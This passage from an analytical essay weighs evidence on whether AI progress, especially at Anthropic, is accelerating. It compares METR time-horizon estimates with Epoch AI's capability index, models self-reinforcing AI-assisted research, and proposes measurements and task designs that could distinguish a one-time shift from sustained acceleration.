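| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.1 | +3.5 |

The gap stayed between one and three points from February to May, rose to six with Claude Fable 5 and fell to three and a half with Claude Opus 5. That looks more like a one-time shift than a lasting acceleration. But each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, and a lasting acceleration from October 2025, to 1.4 times the old rate, also fits tolerably well.

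A pace 1.9 times the old one fits these models badly. By late May, it would have put Anthropic almost eight points above its old trend, but Claude Opus 4.8 was less than two points above it. By July, it would have put Anthropic almost ten points above the trend. So METR's figure can't come from public models alone, at least on Epoch AI's version of the index.

With the unreleased models included, the evidence favors a faster growth rate over a one-time jump. According to thezvi, a single jump no longer explains the data because progress after Mythos continued at the faster pace. Readers have to take this largely on trust, since outsiders can't test Models 2 to 4. The data also cover a short period. Two separate jumps, one in spring 2026 and another that autumn, would produce a steep trend line even if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

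### How both findings can hold

The frontier, meaning the best score by any company, can rise steadily while one company speeds up. In October 2025, OpenAI had the best public models on the ECI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.4 points behind GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI and Google set every ECI record from then until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace before that month without moving Epoch AI's frontier line.

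Once the faster-improving company leads, the frontier rises at that company's pace for as long as it stays ahead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. This increase did not require either company to speed up. Similarly, a bend in the frontier of AI ability might mean only that a faster-improving company had overtaken a slower one.

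Including models from all other developers also lowers METR's own estimate of the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its rise since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If tuning inflated the competitors' growth before October 2025, their later speed-up would look too small.

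If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, 1.4 is closer to the truth, but if competitors' scores were inflated, 1.9 is closer. The 1.4 estimate is close to the 1.35 from the fit to Epoch AI's 13 record-setting models, but the two calculations share many of the same models, so they aren't independent evidence.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Epoch AI plots models by public release date, while METR included models that Anthropic had trained but not released. If Anthropic releases its models after a constant delay, the public trend should steepen too, but later. The public trend could stay straight for longer only if the delay kept growing or Anthropic didn't release its best models.

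Comparing the two kinds of evidence also requires converting index points into time horizons. Across six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling of the 50% horizon corresponded to an increase of about 3.8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 3.3 months, close to the pace METR measured. If the ratio stays the same, linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the horizon, and ECI growth 1.9 times as fast would cut a doubling time of 3.6 months to 1.9 months.

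The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon need not stay constant. If longer tasks require fewer new skills, as AI 2027 predicts, each doubling should take fewer points than the last. The horizon's doubling time could then shrink even if the ECI rose linearly. A doubling corresponded to 4.1 points from GPT-4 to o3 and 3.1 points from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6. A drop is what we would expect if the acceleration were sustained, but given METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the later figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.7 points.

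All these measures rely heavily on tasks whose results can be checked. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI doubled its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, but Naam finds that time horizons on real work grew much more slowly than benchmarks had suggested. Anthropic could therefore have accelerated on well-specified tasks without accelerating as much in the rest of its research.

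### Whether faster research can keep accelerating itself

AI help could raise the pace of research once or keep raising it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated from this increase that coding agents alone let researchers get more than twice as much done, under each of several standard economic models. Others at METR disagree.

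A simple formula shows roughly why the answer is so much smaller than eight. Suppose a researcher's output is

$$Q = K^{s} W^{1-s}$$

where $K$ is code, $W$ is all other work and $s$ is the importance of code. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of $8^s$, which is 2 if $s$ is one third and 2.8 if $s$ is one half. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, as Kwa's also does. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is fourfold, and the two results fall to 1.6 and 2.

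Doubling researchers' productivity less than doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose that better algorithms account for half of progress, and that their rate of improvement rises with the square root of research labour, because experiments also need compute. Doubling the labour then makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast, about what Greenblatt had expected. To reach the 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's estimate of AI's share, researchers would have to be about six times as productive, which is half of what Anthropic's staff claimed in the polls and three times Kwa's lower limit. The assumptions are rough, but METR's estimate seems to require either very large productivity gains for researchers or AI that also makes experiments more informative.

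Whether such gains feed on themselves depends on two quantities. As easy ideas run out, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes more research than the last. Call that factor $f$. The improved AI then does more research per month than its predecessor, and $q$ is the factor by which total research effort rises. The time needed for each doubling changes by

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{f}{q}$$

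If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last and research effort rises by a factor of only 1.3, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Research is still faster than it would be without AI help, but progress slows unless something else, such as more compute, makes up the difference. If effort rises by a factor of 1.7, each doubling takes 12% less time, and the acceleration sustains itself. If the two factors are equal, the pace stays constant.

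METR's findings mostly concern $q$. AI's contribution was growing, staff reported bigger gains with each new model, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. There is much less public evidence about $f$, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A pace 1.9 times the old one shows that research effort rose a lot, but not that the rise can outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Showing that would take several successive periods in which the pace rose again, and METR had one such period.

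### Repeated steps and a smooth bend

If METR's figure is right and applies to time horizons, the doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6 months in 2024, and then to 1.9 months in October 2025. These could still be two separate one-time shifts, the first caused by RL and the second by AI-assisted research. But the one-time-shift reading was useful for forecasting because it predicted a constant rate after 2024, and a second shift would contradict that prediction.

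If the earlier change happened in April 2024, the two changes came 18 months apart, and each multiplied the pace of growth by about 1.9. The table compares ways the time horizon could change in the year after October 2026.

| What happens after October 2026 | Doublings in 12 months | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time is still 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| The doubling time stays at 1.9 months | 6.3 | 80-fold |
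| The pace rises smoothly, by a factor of 1.9 every 18 months | 7.9 | 240-fold |
| Another step of the same size comes in April 2027 | 9.2 | 570-fold |

In a forecast of a year or two, assuming a smooth rise in pace instead of another step changes the result by little more than one doubling, which is small compared with the error in METR's estimates for the strongest models. The forecast depends more on whether the pace rises again at all, and even more on whether the second acceleration carries over to time horizons.

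Their forecasts differ further ahead, depending on what triggers each step. If steps come every 18 months, growth is superexponential, but the horizon stays finite on every date. If a step comes after every five doublings, because each new level of ability makes the next improvement easier, the stages take 18 months, then 9.5, then 5, and so on. Infinitely many stages would then fit into 38 months, and the horizon would become infinite in June 2027. This is equivalent to the shrinking-doubling rule, with each doubling taking on average 12% less time than the last.

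Two steps are too few to show which of these patterns applies, or whether there is a pattern. RL and AI-assisted research have different causes, and the arrival of RL in 2024 gave no reason to expect a second step in late 2025. Researchers have to invent a new training method before it can raise the pace, and they may not find another for years. But a company that already uses its models for research gets a better research assistant every time it trains a better model.

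## Which future measurements would tell the readings apart

One more year of time-horizon measurements would probably show whether growth had returned to the old pace of doubling every seven months. Telling steady fast growth from growth that keeps accelerating would take about two years, and by then the best agents may be far beyond any task that researchers can build and time.

### Three projections from one starting point

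Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 100 hours. A 3.6-month doubling time would put the best model at about that level at the end of 2026, three doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. On the one-time shift, the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. On the temporary boost, it returns at once to doubling every 7 months. On sustained acceleration, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The number of doublings after $t$ months is then

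$$n_{\text{shift}} = \frac{t}{3.6}, \qquad n_{\text{boost}} = \frac{t}{7}, \qquad n_{\text{sustained}} = \frac{\ln(1 - t/36)}{\ln 0.9}$$

After $n$ doublings, the horizon is $100 \times 2^n$ hours. For sustained acceleration, $n$ comes from solving the shrinking-doubling formula, which works only for periods shorter than 36 months. After 12 months, the horizon would have grown tenfold (3.33 doublings) under the one-time shift, 14-fold (3.85 doublings) under sustained acceleration and 3.3-fold (1.71 doublings) under the temporary boost. After 24 months, it would have grown 102-fold, about 1,400-fold and 11-fold, respectively.

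| Time from the start | Temporary boost | One-time shift | Sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 180 hours | 320 hours | 330 hours |
| 1 year | 330 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 18 months | 590 hours | 3,200 hours | 9,600 hours |
| 2 years | 1,100 hours | 10,200 hours | 138,000 hours |

After one year, the horizons predicted by a one-time shift and by sustained acceleration differ by only half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. A single model's measured horizon can be off by about a factor of two in either direction, so one measurement could not reliably tell these readings apart. After two years, the predictions differ by nearly four doublings, or a factor of 14. A temporary boost would be distinguishable sooner, since its predicted horizon falls 1.6 doublings behind the one-time shift in the first year, but if the boost faded gradually, the gap would take longer to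 appear.

### How many models would reveal a bend

Fitting a line through several models averages out some of the error. If $n$ models come out evenly over $L$ years, the standard error of the line's slope $b$, in doublings a year, is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{L\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical error in one model's horizon, measured in doublings. If 95% of errors are within a factor of two either way, $\sigma$ is about 0.5. Doubling the period halves the standard error, as does measuring four times as many models over the original period.

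Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records in 21 months, or between seven and eight a year. With eight models in one year, the estimated growth rate would have a standard error of 0.61 doublings a year. The one-time shift predicts 3.33 doublings a year and the temporary boost predicts 1.71. That gap is 2.6 standard errors, so a full return to the old pace would probably be visible within a year. If the doubling time settles at about five months, as in the two-input model, it would take about two years to distinguish that from the old doubling time of seven months.

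A bend is harder to detect, because the slope itself has to change during the period. One way to look for it is to fit separate lines to the first and second halves. Each half has half the models and half the time, which makes each slope's error 2.8 times as large. Subtracting one slope from the other adds a further factor of 1.4, so

$$\mathrm{SE}(b_2 - b_1) \approx \frac{4\,\sigma\sqrt{12}}{L\sqrt{n}}$$

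A true change about 2.8 times as large as this error would have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The table shows how many models are needed to reach that chance.

| Period | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 5% shorter | Record-setters expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 630 | 3,600 | 8 |
| 18 months | 75 | 580 | 12 |
| 2 years | 13 | 150 | 16 |
| 3 years | past measuring | 18 | 24 |

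A bend of 10% per doubling should therefore show after about two years, and a bend of 5% after about three. Better measurement would shorten these times only slightly. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the number of models needed to a quarter, but detecting the 10% bend over 18 months would still take 19 models. Better tests also can't remove all of $\sigma$, because part of it comes from real differences between models released at the same time.

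Todd pointed out in the spring of 2026, writing about Claude Mythos Preview, that a single noisy data point barely moves the best guess of a trend, which is true when the record is long. If the last of 16 models over two years measures at twice its true horizon, the estimated slope rises by 0.17 doublings a year. With eight models over one year, the same error raises the slope by about 0.6 doublings a year, slightly more than the difference between the one-time shift and sustained acceleration.

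#### Errors that more models can't remove

The formulas assume that each model's error is independent, but the models attempt the same tasks, so their errors can be correlated. If a suite's estimated human times are double the true values for only its longest tasks, the best models' time horizons appear to have doubled one extra time. That error is twice the gap between the one-time shift and sustained acceleration after a year. Testing more models on that suite would reduce the estimated uncertainty in the slope without correcting the error.

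ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check whether it gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and measured horizons would grow too slowly, which could hide a real acceleration. Uncertainty in the human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% in the reanalysis. If $\sigma$ also grows by 14%, detecting a bend in the trend takes about 30% more models.

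### Measurements that could decide sooner

The readings assume different causes, so they make different predictions about where and when the pace should change. Testing those predictions is an alternative to waiting two years.

| Measurement | One-time shift | Temporary boost | Sustained acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after RL's share of compute levels off | Stays clearly faster than before 2024 | Returns to about seven months | Keeps rising |
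| Fields that RL reached late | Speed up when RL arrives and stay fast | Speed up when RL arrives, then slow down | Speed up at a certain horizon, or all at once |
| Horizons without reasoning | Little change in 2024 | Little change in 2024 | Speed up too, if better research is the cause |
| Models dated by the end of training | Straight line | Flattens before the public record does | Steepens before the public record does |
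| Companies that use little AI in research | Keep the same pace as heavy users | Slow down along with heavy users | Fall behind heavy users |

#### After RL's share of compute levels off

*METR Time Horizons*, the forecast behind the temporary-boost reading, expected growth to slow once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If companies published how much compute each model used for pretraining and for RL, analysts could find when a company's RL share stopped rising and compare its progress before and after. So far, most leading companies have disclosed too little to determine that date.

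OpenAI's figures on text prediction provide some of the missing evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers publish perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining alone. Because it is measured before RL, perplexity can show whether pretraining was improving at the same time. thezvi warns that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for that.

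The measure is already useful for interpreting growth at OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so fast growth there in late 2026 wouldn't prove that RL was still contributing as much as before. RL's contribution could be fading, as the temporary-boost reading predicts, while better pretraining keeps the overall pace up. Anyone using the growth rate to choose between the readings would have to account for this, though a forecaster who cares only about the pace could ignore it.

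#### Fields that RL reached late

Epoch AI found its evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, so it would help to compare when growth sped up across more fields. If RL caused the acceleration, progress in each field should speed up when developers learn to apply RL to it. If AI-assisted research is the cause, progress in many fields should speed up at about the same time. If long tasks simply become easier to master, progress in each field should speed up at roughly the same horizon, which weaker fields would reach later.

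The same comparison can distinguish the temporary boost from the one-time shift. If the boost is temporary, growth should slow first in the fields where RL was applied first, while it is still speeding up in fields where RL was applied later.

Such a test needs a field with several years of results from before RL, which WeirdML V2 lacked. It also needs tasks that models sometimes get right. The judgment tasks in METR's new suite, as Newsroom America describes them, include designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models scored zero at designing evaluations, so that task can't show how fast they are improving until some model does better. Scoring philosophical arguments is more promising because models can fall short of people by a measurable amount.

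OpenAI's breakdown of its own research by type of task could become another such record. OpenAI reports a 35% success rate for launching training runs, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* lists 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. If OpenAI published rates for the same categories every few months, using a fixed set of tasks in each, readers could see whether agents were improving faster at work that is easy to check.

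#### Horizons with reasoning switched off

Researchers can also measure the time horizon of a model that has to answer without writing out a chain of thought. Much of RL's benefit comes through long chains of thought, so if RL caused the 2024 speed-up, these no-reasoning horizons should have stayed close to their old trend. But better algorithms and pretraining should lengthen them too.

The 2026 paper *Think Fast* put the no-reasoning horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the tests on GPT-6 Astra and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's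 AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

The new estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would do on long tasks. Astra got at least 98% of the answers right on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the results did little to constrain the upper end of the fitted curve. On the short-answer benchmarks, the real results gave a best fit of 2.5 hours with no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Other choices of imaginary benchmarks gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, and a reader objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results.

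Astra's raw scores don't depend on any of this. Answering immediately, it solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. It also solved 55% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5, and matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The two models had different instructions, but the researchers doubt this mattered much.

If the horizon rose from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40, it doubled 2.3 to 3.7 times between the two models. This is evidence against the idea that recent progress depends entirely on longer chains of thought, and it fits the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining. This result can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, which would take several later models and a suite with much longer questions. Switching reasoning off may also not eliminate it completely. When the researchers added a count from 1 to 500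 to each question, Astra's mathematics score rose by 12 points, so the model apparently used the extra text to do more work before answering.

#### Unreleased models, dated by the end of training

Companies choose release dates for commercial and safety reasons, so the date a model finished training better indicates when its developer could build a model of that ability. If models were dated by the end of training, a slowdown or acceleration would show up months before it appeared in the public record.

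The choice of points matters in METR's graph of Anthropic's models, which dprkay (2026) redrew in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. Two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones, and dprkay took each pair to be versions of one pretrained model. The internal version was ahead by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks' progress at METR's estimated 29 points a year. A jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fitted the graph quite well. After another year, that line and METR's would be only about four points apart, so it would take several more models to choose between them.

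The models exist, but outsiders depend on the companies for information about them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, which could allow regular investigations instead of a single one. The access remains at Anthropic's discretion, and critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even a bare list of scores and training dates would help tell the readings apart, and it would reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than the evidence the company redacted.

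#### Companies that use AI less in research

If AI-assisted research keeps shortening the doubling time, the companies that use AI most should pull away from the rest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole frontier. OpenAI's rate is far below the 29 points a year that METR found at Anthropic, although the two companies' indexes contain different tests.

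However, OpenAI is a heavy user of AI. Its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. If heavy use were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's scores should have shown more of that speedup. But much of the increase in use is so recent that it may not have affected finished models yet, so OpenAI's next few models will be more informative than its last few.

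A comparison with companies that really do use little AI is also imperfect, because they have less compute, tend to be smaller, and can train on the output of the leaders' models, which lets them speed up without AI researchers of their own. The comparison also has to account for spending. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration but leave open how much came from AI.

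A company could avoid most of these problems by running a trial in which randomly chosen research teams work without agents for a few months. It would sacrifice a lot to do so, judging by OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, whose median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents for three months. The trial would measure only the current benefit of AI, so the company would have to repeat it with later models to learn whether the benefit was growing fast enough to sustain itself.

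### Events that could imitate a change of pace

Deliberate limits on AI development could make steady growth look like a fading boost. Zvi notes that companies or governments may decide to slow or pause development. If a six-month pause falls within two years of otherwise steady growth, a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.8 months. Pachocki also presented perplexity as a basis for future agreements on pacing. If companies agreed to a perplexity limit, pretraining would slow down by choice, and the slowdown would not be evidence of how far RL can go.

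Delayed releases can be even more misleading. Suppose companies release their models as soon as they finish training them, but a year later hold them back for six months. The models released during that year represent only six months of progress, so the doubling time seems to double to 7.2 months. That is almost exactly what the temporary boost predicts, even though the companies are improving their models as fast as before. Shrinking delays have the opposite effect and can look like sustained acceleration.

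Slower growth in compute would lengthen the doubling time, as in the two-input model, even if RL worked as well as before. A sudden increase in compute can make the doubling time look misleadingly short. Todd mentions that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. If its training compute also grew fivefold, Anthropic made 14 months of the usual fourfold annual growth in one step, and later models could seem slow for a while.

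A change of task suite could by itself make the wrong reading look right. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 added 0.75 doublings a year to the measured pace since 2024, more than the first-year gap between the one-time shift and sustained acceleration. TH2 changes the suite again. Testing many of the same models on both suites would address this, but METR (2026) re-estimated fewer than half of its models for TH1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. For the next suite, METR would have to test today's models while it can still run them.

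In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and warned that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models. Only about eight models set a record each year, so missing three makes any change in slope noticeably harder to detect.

### What the new tasks must be like

If the one-time shift reading is right, a 100-hour time horizon would grow to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, after one year. Measuring that growth would require tasks both shorter and longer than 1,000 hours. The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours.

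Each long task must be a single connected problem, not a bundle of shorter ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A better example is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The task also needs a clear goal, a reliable way to score the result and protection against cheating. Some models must fail it, or it can't set an upper limit on any model's horizon.

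A task's size alone is a poor guide to its difficulty. By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly, and either job would take one person weeks or months. Cotra infers from this that METR may struggle to find new software tasks of the same kind that are hard enough. But a reader of Todd's article pointed out that a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project with a million lines of code. Horizons might rise quickly on a suite made only of compilers and browsers, but not on one that also included planning and leading such a project. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would test the claim that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to the longest ones.

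The largest obstacle is measuring how long the tasks take humans. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, having three people attempt each of 30 tasks of 1,000 hours would take 90,000 hours and cost at least $4.5 million. Each attempt would last six months, and at a 3.6-month doubling time, the best horizon would more than triple before the first attempts finished. If the tasks lengthened as fast as the horizon, the cost would also grow tenfold a year.

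Running the agents costs less but still takes considerable time and money. METR usually runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total, and completing and checking them takes at least one or two weeks. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need more than eight days of continuous running for a single 1,000-hour task. If each run used the $10,000 that METR allowed in its July 2026 research test, six runs on each of 30 tasks would cost $1.8 million for one model.

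METR will therefore have to rely on estimated human times for most of the longest tasks. For choosing between the readings, an error that changes with task length matters more than one that multiplies every estimate by the same factor. To check for this, the same experts could estimate tasks from 10 to 1,000 hours without knowing which ones METR had already timed, and METR could compare their estimates with the measured times. If the estimates were off by the same factor from 10 to 100 hours, that would be some reason to trust the slope beyond 100 hours, although nobody could verify it there without paying for some of the six-month attempts.
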